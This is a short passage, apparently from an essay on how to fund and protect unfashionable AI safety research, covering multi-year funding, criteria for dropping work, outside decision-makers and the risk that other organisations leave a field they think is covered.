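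Money for unfashionable research would need protection for perhaps five years, because a committee that reviewed it every year would be most likely to cut it when the work was least fashionable. But people also abandon research because it has failed, so whoever chooses the work should state when it would become valuable, for example if current safety methods stopped working or powerful AI took more than ten years to arrive, and drop it if those circumstances became very unlikely. People from outside the largest funder should make some of these choices, since the funder's staff may have the same blind spots that left the work without support.

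If powerful AI arrives within a year, the group will have kept ten people from more urgent work, which is a small loss unless they have rare skills needed in an emergency. A greater danger is that other organisations will leave an area more readily because they think somebody is looking after it, even though one or two people can only preserve a line of research, not do the work of the 20 who left. Banks may similarly take more risks if they expect a rescue.
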